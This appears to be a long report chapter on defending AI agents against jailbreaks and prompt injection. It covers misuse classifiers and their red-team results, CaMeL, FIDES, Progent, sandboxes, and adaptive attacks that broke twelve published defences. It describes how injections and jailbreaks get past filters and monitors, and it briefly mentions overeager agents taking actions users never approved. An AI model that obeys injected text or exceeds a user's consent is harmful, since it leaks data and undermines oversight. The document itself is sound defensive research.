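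When the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines both scores in nearly equal parts. Combining them works better if their errors are independent. On about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts, the scores of the probe and the separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a small separate classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two separate classifiers. But the attempts came from an existing collection, so they don't show how independent the errors remain when an attacker tries to fool both.

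The researchers paid human testers to find techniques that would get the model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A language model graded each answer against a list of details, and an answer counted as harmful if it contained at least half as much of that detail as an unguarded model's answer. The researchers classed a technique as a high-risk flaw if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

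| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (first generation = 100) | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

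The final system clearly saves money, with an overhead that Anthropic puts at about 1 per cent of the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The evidence on security is weaker, because testers found so few flaws. The three newer systems together had eight flaws in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first generation, so the improvement is probably real. But the single flaw found in 198,000 attempts on the system with the probe doesn't show that the probe made it safer, because the two classifiers in sequence would average between one and two flaws in that many attempts. The tests also differed in the models being guarded and in some of the questions and rewards, which makes the results harder to compare.

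Anthropic reports that no tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Testers also found none for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but experts outside the bounty programme later broke it with considerable effort and automated tools, according to a footnote in the paper. The company also advertises an 87 per cent fall in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. The rebuilt first-generation system refused only 0.073 per cent of traffic, so the new design seems to account for little of that fall.

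### One model under two names

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone and had classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competitor). Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend important software and infrastructure. *Behold Mythos!*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable also gave weaker answers on how to build cutting-edge AI.

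When a classifier flagged a request to Fable, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it, and the user was told about the switch. A false alarm therefore does less harm, because the user gets a weaker answer instead of a refusal. Anthropic said at the launch that this fallback affected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That figure is not comparable with the 0.05 per cent above, which is a share of requests, because a session can include many requests. Fable's filters were also much broader and at first caught most questions about biology and chemistry, whereas the older ones covered a narrow set of questions about weapons.

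Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It intends this "safety margin" to keep an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary from reaching anything dangerous. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

The safety margin was soon tested in public for the first time. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated one. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. It then trained a classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also blocked a larger number of harmless everyday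 programming requests. Anthropic restored Fable on 1 July. It believes the technique reached only into the safety margin, and has since worked with others on a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

In August the company loosened the biology filter. It rewrote the constitution to specify which harmless uses were exempt, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent. Fable could now interpret a patient's laboratory results, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

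### Checking what the agent is about to do

With an agent, the defender can also put a filter between the model's request to use a tool and the software that carries it out. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user to approve each command or file change. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97 per cent of these requests, and it suspects that many click without reading. Auto Mode, which became the default on most of Anthropic's paid plans in August 2026, uses classifiers to decide instead.

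Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one layer of defense for what Claude reads and another for what it does. In the first layer, a probe scans files, web pages and other tool results before they reach Claude. If something looks like a prompt injection, the probe adds a warning to distrust the content and return to the user's request. Claude still receives the content, so this layer depends on Claude following the warning.

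The second layer examines actions. Reading files and editing inside the user's project go ahead without a check because these actions are harmless or easy to undo. A classifier compares every other proposed action with the user's messages and a list of rules. Its quick first stage answers only yes or no and errs towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons about the actions the first has flagged. In Anthropic's tests, adding this stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent but let more dangerous actions through.

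The classifier in this layer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot influence the classifier's decision, and removes the content the agent has read so that an injection never reaches the classifier. If the recruiter's agent worked this way, the classifier would receive the request to score some CVs and a proposed email sending the other applicants' files to a stranger. It could block the email without receiving the hidden line.

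This is a practical way to make two filters' errors more independent, since text that misleads the first layer never reaches the second. But withholding that text also limits what the classifier can check. If the marketplace agent used the same design and proposed a refund of $1,074.99, the classifier would have the user's requirement that refunds follow the order record, but not the record itself, so it could not determine that the right figure was $899.99. Anthropic accepts a similar weakness. When an agent acts on a job number that the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

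In most of the missed actions that Anthropic examined, however, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A user who asks an agent to tidy up some proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. These cases came from an overeager agent, but an attacker could exploit the same ambiguity. Anthropic has therefore added rules that the classifier should never approve the worst actions, such as sending code or passwords outside, even if the user requests them.

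When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job, so a false alarm usually leads to only one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This limit prevents an agent under an attacker's influence from trying variations indefinitely.

Claude in Chrome, which operates a user's web browser, also has one classifier for incoming content and one for actions. Anthropic reports in *Use Claude in Chrome safely* that fewer than 0.08 per cent of attacks succeeded in its own tests. The same page advises people not to let Claude manage their financial accounts or handle medical information, which suggests that the company has limited trust in that figure.

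### The case against heavy filtering

Filters block some users more often than the average suggests. Fewer than 5 per cent of Fable sessions triggered a fallback, but CovertSwarm's *Claude Fable 5* says that for people who test security for a living, "that 5% is the job". CovertSwarm is a security-testing firm, so it has an interest in the matter, but the point applies to biologists too. The people blocked most often include those who find and repair the weaknesses that criminals would use.

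The Amazon episode strengthens this complaint. Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code as Fable. Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the technique, which caused more false alarms for programmers. A determined attacker could have switched to another model, so the extra filtering probably did more to reassure the government than to prevent attacks.

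Critics also fear that a very low attack success rate could make a firm overconfident, leading it to give its agent access to accounts it would otherwise have kept separate. A filter also protects a model only when the developer runs the model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run it without the filter.

Anthropic says that completely preventing universal jailbreaks is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect and stop them before they are widely used. To help with detection, it keeps 30 days of traffic from its most capable models, which can reveal attacks spread over many requests. It offers vetted researchers special access for work the filters block, and argues that without a broad biology filter it would have had to delay Fable's release by weeks or months.

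The 85 per cent cut in biology fallbacks supports both sides. It suggests that most of what the filter blocked was harmless, as the critics thought, and that Anthropic could fix the problem within two months of the launch. The argument about delay holds only while a filter makes release safe, and by the autumn Anthropic had decided that its filters were not good enough for its next models.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disclosed on 30 November 2026 that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The passage, which Johnson (2026) quotes in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, does not define that standard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that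 whether people can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and on how the developer tests them.

The pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay. Many headlines treated the two as one. The delay is meant to give the company time for work on alignment and on protecting the model's weights from theft, and no incident prompted it, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Nolan also reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safeguards and related work and was moving more than 100 others. Three months after defending a crude filter in August as a trade-off for releasing Fable early, the company was holding back finished models, and delaying the income from them, because their filters were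 not ready.

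## How can a system stay safe when its model is fooled?

Training and filters are meant to keep hostile text from influencing a model, but sometimes both fail. A firm can prepare for this by using ordinary software to restrict which actions its agent may take. Even if a hidden line in a CV completely fools the model, the software will still stop the agent from sending the other applicants' files to a stranger. The ideas behind such software date from the 1970s, when engineers had to protect shared computers from programs they could not trust.

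### Old rules for untrustworthy programs

Narisetty and colleagues trace current designs to a few of these ideas:

- Least privilege means that a program gets only the permissions its task requires.
- Complete mediation means that something checks every access to a protected resource, every time.
- A reference monitor is the component that does this checking. Nobody should be able to bypass it or tamper with it, and it should be small enough for people to verify.
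- Biba's integrity rule lowers a program to the trust level of the least trustworthy data it has read, and forbids it to alter anything above that level.

For agents, these ideas mean that a model must not authorise a sensitive action after it has read untrusted content. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) bases all its designs on much the same principle.

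In its strictest form, the rule means that software removes the email tool from the recruiter's agent as soon as the agent opens a CV. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves that this prevents leaks under certain assumptions. The proof compares the agent with an imaginary twin that follows the same plan under the same restrictions but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is secure if an attacker can learn from it only what they could also have learned from the twin. Suppose an assistant's job is to send its owner's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that obtains the calendar would not count as a leak, because an honest request would have obtained it too, but one that obtains a password reset code would, because the twin would never send one.

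Dongol shows that any agent with a fixed plan is secure in this sense if, by the time it first reads untrusted content, software has permanently withdrawn every tool an injection could use. The proof assumes that each injected instruction produces a single tool call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. If an agent reads a stranger's email, then a secret, and only then loses its email tool, an injection in the email can make it send the secret before the tool is withdrawn. Withdrawing the tool between the two reads isn't enough either, because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session.

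The proof covers leaks but not other sabotage, and Dongol points out that even a monitor that blocked every action would satisfy it. The recruiter wants the agent to read CVs and then invite the best candidates, which the strict rule forbids. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to let an agent act after reading untrusted text without letting that text determine the action.

### One request through CaMeL

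In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between a privileged model and a quarantined model. Only the privileged model can use tools, and it never reads untrusted text, which goes to the quarantined model instead. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, builds on this idea. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains it with the example of a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The user adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes.

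CaMeL gives the privileged model this request and a description of the tools, but not the notes. The model writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. In simplified form, the plan could look like this:

```
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes()
doc_name = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
address  = ask_quarantined_model("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
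document = fetch_document(doc_name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the plan line by line. It gives the notes to the quarantined model, which must answer in a set format, such as an email address. The interpreter stores each answer in a variable that the privileged model never reads.

Suppose someone else who can edit the notes has added two hidden lines. The first tells the assistant to forward the user's inbox, but it has no effect because the quarantined model has no email tool and cannot add a step to the plan. The second gives a false address for Bob. The quarantined model may well return that address, and the plan would then send the document to the attacker with its steps unchanged. DeepMind's researchers identified this as a flaw in the original two-model design, which protects the choice of steps but not the data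 passing through them.

CaMeL therefore attaches labels to each value. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. Values computed from other values inherit their history:

| Value | Where it came from | What the label tells the interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| `notes` | A file that other people can edit | Untrusted |
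| `doc_name` | The notes, through the quarantined model | Untrusted |
| `address` | The notes, through the quarantined model | Untrusted |
| `document` | The user's own storage, selected by `doc_name` | Only certain people may read it |

Before sending the email, the interpreter runs a policy, a short piece of code that checks the recipient, the attachment and their labels, then allows or denies the call. A sensible policy would allow the email if the user had already approved the address or if the recipient already had permission to read the document. The attacker's address fails both tests, so the interpreter requests the user's approval, whether or not the hidden line fooled the quarantined model.

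The check has gaps. If Bob has a new address, the user gets the same question and has to know the right answer. An attacker could also change the document's name instead of the address, and if Bob was allowed to read that other file, he would receive it by mistake.

The labels are useful only because the privileged model wrote the plan before anyone opened the notes. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal treatment of such systems, points out that an ordinary agent would always fail the check. Such an agent chooses each action after reading the results of earlier ones, so anything it writes after opening the notes, even an address the user typed, may depend on them.

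### What CaMeL costs

Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026), in *CapLite*, ran CaMeL with 15 open-weight models on AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks that Meta also used:

| | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without an attack | 59.4% | 24.9% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 50.2% | 27.2% |
| Successful attacks, out of 13,935 | 2,322 | 20 |
| Tokens per task | 28,000 | 93,700 |

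CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but it used more than three times as many tokens and completed fewer than half as many tasks when there was no attack. Much of that loss came from models that program badly. Thirteen of the 15 models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and eight of the 15 failed to produce a working program in more than 15 per cent of tasks. The interpreter sends a faulty program back for up to ten rounds of repair, which uses many more tokens. Within Google's Gemma 4 family, the share of tasks without a working program fell from 22.9 per cent to 3.3 per cent as the models got larger. CaMeL's developers worked mainly with large hosted models, so these figures probably exaggerate the drawbacks for a firm that uses one.

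Xu and colleagues also promote a rival design, CapLite. The model doesn't write a program in CapLite, which allows an action only if the recipient, amount or destination appears in the user's own request. No attack succeeded in the same 13,935 trials, and CapLite used fewer tokens than an undefended agent. But even when there was no attack, it completed only 28.1 per cent of tasks. It would also always stop to ask about Bob's address, because the address appears only in the notes.

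Slowness is another drawback. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that delays can exceed ten seconds when the quarantined model processes ten emails, and suggests storing safe plans for common requests. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL checks each policy only when the plan reaches the relevant step. If a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network, a plan without that approval may run for a long time before it fails. Their extension checks the whole plan first and gives the privileged model feedback on what to correct.

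### Simpler ways to keep reading and acting apart

CaMeL is an elaborate version of one of six design patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees with current models, so they recommend building agents for specific jobs and trading some flexibility for security.

| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
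|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change details, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Distort the answer about that document |
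| Dual LLM | A privileged model handles untrusted text only as named variables | Change what a variable contains |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program in advance, as in CaMeL | Change values, unless a policy catches them |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose | Influence the first step but not the later ones |

The map-reduce pattern suits the recruiter. A separate isolated model reads each CV and returns only a score or fixed facts, such as years of experience. Ordinary code then ranks the candidates. This limits the damage but doesn't protect the ranking, because an instruction hidden in a CV can't make the system email anyone or lower a rival's score, but it can still raise its author's own. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are not very worried about this, because an applicant could achieve the same with a particularly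 good-looking CV. That comparison understates the problem, since a recruiter can question a candidate about an impressive claim but not about an instruction nobody saw.

A system can also let untrusted text inform a plan by restricting the answers drawn from that text. In *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025), the quarantined model can send the privileged one only numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a fixed list. A shopping agent, for example, receives two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review, showing how favourable and how relevant it is. There are 121 possible pairs, so a review can convey less than seven bits of information, far too little to spell out a command. The design also limits the length of lists, because a long enough series of numbers could encode text.

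They built three agents and attacked each with and without the defence:

| Agent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks that worked, undefended | Attacks that worked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | 90% | 91% | 63% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | 68.3% | 45% | 98.9% | 0% |

The scheduling agent lost nothing, because a list of free times contains almost everything it needs from an email. The bug-fixing agent lost a third of its successes. It received the type of bug and the location of the suspicious code, but not the user's explanation of what went wrong. Choosing the fields for that agent also took considerable testing. The zeros cover only attacks that give the agent a new task. A dishonest bug report could still direct the agent to the wrong file. Jacob and colleagues treat this as deception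 and leave it out of their definition of prompt injection.

### Labels without a complete plan

Microsoft's FIDES keeps CaMeL's labels but lets the agent work step by step. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each piece of data one label for trust and another for confidentiality. When the agent combines *x* and *y*, the result is trusted only if both were trusted, and its permitted readers are

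readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*).

If Ann, Bo and Cy may read one file, and Bo, Cy and Di may read another, only Bo and Cy may read a summary of both. FIDES can use these labels to enforce two policies. The agent may take a consequential action only on the basis of trusted data, and it may send information only to people allowed to read it.

On its own, the first policy would disable an agent as soon as it read an email. FIDES therefore hides a tool's result in a variable whenever reading it would lower the conversation's trust level. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague. The agent passes the hidden emails to an isolated model, receives the summary as another hidden variable, and puts that variable in the message. The agent has read nothing untrusted, so it can still choose the recipient. The policy can require a trusted recipient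 while allowing untrusted text in the body.

FIDES also accounts for how much information an answer can carry. A yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email carries at most one bit, so a firm may let it influence an action that free text is not allowed to influence.

Labels could also stop the inflated refund that a spending cap would miss. If the marketplace agent passes on the buyer's false figure, the figure is still labeled as coming from the buyer's evidence, and a policy can reject any amount that did not come from the order record.

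FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo when given suitable policies. With GPT-4o and the policies enforced, it completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent, and with OpenAI's o1, 16 per cent more. With the policy checks switched off, it completed 6.3 per cent fewer, because the hidden variables were harder for the model to use.

### Rules for each tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that a firm can add without rebuilding its agent. The defence sits between the agent and its tools and checks each call against a list of rules, such as "post on Slack, but only to Alice". It blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

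Suppose the user asks the agent to do the weekly tasks in Alice's email. The first rules allow only a search for that email. The tasks turn out to include posting to Slack a summary of recent messages, so the model proposes rules that let the agent read messages and post to Slack. If one of those messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the model may be fooled into proposing a rule that allows that too.

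A separate program, called a solver, checks every proposal. If *P* is the set of calls the current rules allow and *P′* the set under the new ones, the solver determines whether

*P′* ⊆ *P*.

New rules take effect at once if they allow nothing beyond what the current rules allow. Otherwise, someone must approve them. The agent's powers therefore cannot grow without that approval, even if an attacker has deceived both the agent and the model that writes the rules.

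With GPT-4o in both roles, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1 per cent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent on another benchmark, ASB, with little effect on the agent's usefulness. Shi and colleagues simulated a user who approved every expansion, so the solver's guarantee had no effect on these results, which mainly show how well GPT-4o wrote rules. Fewer attacks succeeded when software denied every expansion, and none did when a person reviewed the rules. Only 6 per cent of changes needed approval.

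Narisetty and colleagues repeated the AgentDojo test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both agent and rule-writer. They also wrote an adaptive attack that presented the harmful action as a routine, authorised step, in the hope that the rule-writer would permit it. These are the average attack success rates over three runs:

| Application | No defence | Progent | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
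| Banking | 19% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

This large reduction comes from a small study, with eight user tasks per application. No attack worked in the workspace even without a defence, so the evidence comes only from banking and Slack. The adaptive attack was a single handwritten template. Its politer wording may have made the agent less likely to obey, so the low success rate could be due to a weak attack as much as a strong defence. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under standard attack from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The researchers' company, LaunchSafe, is building products on this type of defence.

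Xu and colleagues' larger test suggests that the rule-writer is Progent's weak part. When each agent's own model wrote the rules, Progent let through 676 of 13,935 attacks across 15 models, compared with 20 for CaMeL. Within two model families, the larger models let through more attacks because they followed injected instructions more often. By contrast, *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports no successful attacks on Progent when people wrote the rules.

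Rules meant to stop attacks can also block legitimate actions. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a strict list of permitted actions on two current models, with 20 attacks in a simulated bank. No attack succeeded on either model even without the list, so the list had none to prevent. But it cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100 to 80 per cent, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee.

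Rules also work poorly when a single tool can do almost anything. A rule can easily restrict who receives an email, but a command line is harder to restrict because it accepts whole programs, and the same command may be harmless or destructive depending on the files it touches. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to agents that use a command line and found no measurable improvement in security, though this result applies only to those adaptations.

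The main designs differ in what they guarantee and what they cost:

| Design | What software can guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Untrusted text cannot add steps, and values must satisfy a policy before use | Policies to write, more tokens, programs that fail |
| Type-directed separation | The planning model receives only numbers and fixed choices | A format for each job, and lost detail |
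| FIDES | Untrusted data cannot trigger consequential actions or send information to the wrong people | A correct label for every source |
| Progent | No call outside the rules, and no wider rules without approval | Extra model calls, and dependence on whoever writes the rules |

All these guarantees assume that the labels and rules are right.

### Sandboxes and logged-out browsing

Companies have mostly started with simpler restrictions. A sandbox isolates a program so that it can reach only certain files and network addresses. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend one for an agent that writes and runs code to analyse a company's database. An injection could still make the agent write harmful code, but that code could not damage the company's live systems or contact an outside server. It could, however, put confidential figures into a chart that the agent shows to the wrong person.

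OpenAI launched its programming agent Codex in May 2025 with internet access switched off while the agent worked, and later let users permit particular sites. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code that October. The sandbox restricts both file and network access, because an agent with an open network connection could send out any password it can read, and an agent with unrestricted file access might find a way to restore its connection. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) moves this kind of restriction into the kernel, the core of an operating system, and gives the agent access only to the functions its task needs.

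A browser agent needs the internet, so the developer has to limit what it can do there. OpenAI's Atlas lets the user run the agent logged out of all websites. A hostile page may then mislead the agent but cannot use it to get into the user's email or bank account. The agent can still compare prices while logged out, but this protection isn't available for tasks that require an account.

### Users who approve everything

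Most products ask the user to confirm sensitive actions. This works in principle because the user knows what they asked for, but Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve nearly every request. Willison notes that even experts have lapses, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

Even an alert user would fail to catch some harmful requests. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that few people can judge a technical command, that an email can hide data in invisible characters, and that reviewing a message is much harder on a voice assistant than on a screen. A programming agent may also add a harmful package to a list of requirements for the user to install later.

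Safety also depends on exactly what the user approves. Dongol describes an agent whose owner, Alice, approves a reply to an email. If the software treats her approval as permission to use the email tool once, an injected instruction can make the agent send her private data first. The software then blocks the real reply because the approval has already been used. If Alice instead approves the exact text and recipient, the injected email fails. Even then, an attacker who can time each step may learn a little, because the reply goes out early in the rare case where the private data and the approved text are identical.

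The best remedy for users tired of permission requests is to ask them less often. Anthropic reported that its sandbox reduced these requests by 84 per cent in internal use, because the agent could work freely inside it. Progent's solver also reduces requests, since only the few changes that widen the agent's powers need approval.

### Where the guarantees end

Every system based on labels depends on someone assigning the first ones correctly. Most designs trust whatever the user enters, including text pasted from emails and web pages, so they treat any injection in that text as the user's own words. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabeled data as trusted, so one forgotten label can undo the protection. Meeting notes can be hard to label because the file may belong to the user and sit in the user's own storage, but other people can write in it.

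These systems also control actions but do little about text. If a hidden line persuades the recruiter's agent to describe a weak candidate as outstanding, the agent makes no sensitive tool call. The recruiter reads the summary and makes the bad decision. CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this kind of harm, and CapLite has no defence against an attack that only adds a sentence to the agent's final answer.

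Information can also escape without passing through a labelled value. Suppose an agent visits a web page only if a confidential file contains a certain name. The page's address contains nothing confidential, but the page's owner learns from the visit that the name is in the file. Researchers call this a side channel, and CaMeL's developers demonstrated two against their own system. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such indirect leaks in FIDES, because they would have had to forbid almost every outward action once the agent had read anything secret.

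The hardest case is the online to-do list, because nobody can write the plan before reading the list. In a simulated bank, attacks from *AutoDojo* on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time when the user specified everything, and 66.7 per cent of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside text. CaMeL and similar systems can ask the user to approve each action, but this brings back the problem of users tiring of approval requests. Narisetty and colleagues consider this case the deepest open problem in the area, because nobody has a principled account of which tasks of this kind a system can secure.

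### What companies have adopted

Large developers have adopted parts of these designs, and Google has gone furthest in public. In December 2025 it described a second model in the Chrome browser's agent that checks each proposed action against the user's goal and can veto it. This model sees a description of the action but not the raw web page. Google said it based this design partly on the two-model pattern and CaMeL. Chrome also limits which websites the agent can read or act on during a task, and asks the user before making purchases or sending messages. Like CaMeL, Chrome keeps one model away from raw web content, but it relies on that model's judgment instead of a fixed plan, so it lacks CaMeL's guarantee.

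Microsoft has published FIDES's code with a tutorial for developers. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, advises that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three things: exposure to untrusted content, access to private data, and the power to change things or communicate with outsiders. Following this advice requires no new software. The recruiter's agent has all three, so under Meta's rule a person would have to supervise it. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to OpenAI's toolkit for building agents and to LangChain, a popular alternative. This shows that developers could use Progent, but it isn't evidence that many do.

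Consumer products are moving toward agents that act without being asked, such as OpenAI's Dots, and these designs suit such agents poorly. CaMeL's protection starts from a plan based on the user's request, and an agent that answers an incoming email on its own initiative has no such request.

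## How is resistance measured, and why have published scores misled?

Researchers tested CaMeL, FIDES and Progent mainly on the injections in AgentDojo, which predate the defences. A low attack success rate therefore shows that a defence stops existing attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and then write new ones.

### Static and adaptive tests

A fixed set of attacks like this is called a static benchmark. A recruiter could make a small one by collecting 500 hidden lines from CVs and counting how many raise a candidate's score. Such a test is easy to repeat and allows a fair comparison of two screeners. But if a developer has trained a screener on those 500 lines or similar ones, it may resist all 500 and still follow a new line that an applicant writes later.

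In an adaptive attack, the attacker writes text to beat a particular defence, observes the result and revises the text. The idea follows an old rule of security engineering. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy had a full description of it, so long as the key remained secret. Engineers now assume more generally that the attacker knows how a defence works, because designs leak and anyone who can use a product can experiment on it. A cipher's owner can replace a stolen key, but most defences for language models have no key, so once attackers have learned to beat a defence, its owner has to retrain or rebuild it.

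### Twelve defences, attacked again

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, applied this rule to twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had little commercial reason to publicise how easily such defences fail.

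All the attacks followed the same loop. The attacker proposed some text, observed how the defended system responded, kept whatever came closest to working and used it to propose more. The team used four kinds of attacker:

- A gradient method calculates from the model's weights which tokens to change.
- A reinforcement-learning method trains a language model to write attacks, rewarding it for progress.
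- A search method keeps a pool of candidate texts and has a language model vary the best ones.
- More than 500 people took part in an online competition to break some of the defences.

The automated attackers achieved these results:

| Defence | How it works | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell what to trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
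| RPO | Adds a computed safety text to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter prompts with a classifier | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters prompts with a classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret | Every case tested |
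| MELON | Reruns the agent on a harmless task and flags tool calls made in both runs | 95% |

Far fewer attacks had succeeded in static testing. Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as few as 1 per cent of AgentDojo's own attacks, and Meta SecAlign had reported 2 per cent.

The trained defences often failed against text that imitated a system message, which fits the finding of Ye and colleagues that models identify who is speaking by how the text sounds. Many successful injections read like ordinary office policy, so a filter could catch them only by also blocking legitimate emails. Against MELON, the search method succeeded 76 per cent of the time with no knowledge of the defence and 95 per cent with full knowledge, so most of its success came from feedback and persistence.

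On a selected group of scenarios, the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them, while the search method succeeded in 69 per cent. However, that comparison was between hundreds of people and one program, and OpenAI's GPT-Red has since beaten human attackers in a contest to attack GPT-5.1.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power. Against the filters, the search method also received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, which a real product would probably hide. The study tested whether each defence could fail, and it gives little indication of what resources a criminal would need to break one. The percentages also come from different tests, so PIGuard's 71 per cent doesn't show that it is the best of the twelve defences. The researchers still consider filters worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks.

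Researchers on image classifiers had learned the same lesson years earlier, after simple attacks broke many defences that top conferences had accepted. One reason it had to be learned again is that attacks on text take more compute than attacks on images. A well-known gradient method for text uses 500 rounds of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise 20 tokens, so it is much easier to test a defence with a downloaded list of old attacks.

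None of the twelve defences was a system like CaMeL, which limits an agent's actions through ordinary software. Narisetty and colleagues warn that confidence in such systems rests on the same kind of static test. They expect these systems to be harder to attack, because an attacker has to achieve something harmful within fixed rules instead of just fooling a classifier. Their own adaptive attack on Progent failed, but they used only one template and tested it on a small model. Nobody has yet attacked these systems as thoroughly as Nasr and colleagues attacked the twelve.

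### One attempt or a hundred

An attack success rate also depends on how often the attacker may try. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and no attempt affects another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the attacker succeeds at least once with probability

*P*(*k*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Published figures for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, make it possible to check this formula against a real model:

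| Attempts | Predicted from the first figure | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
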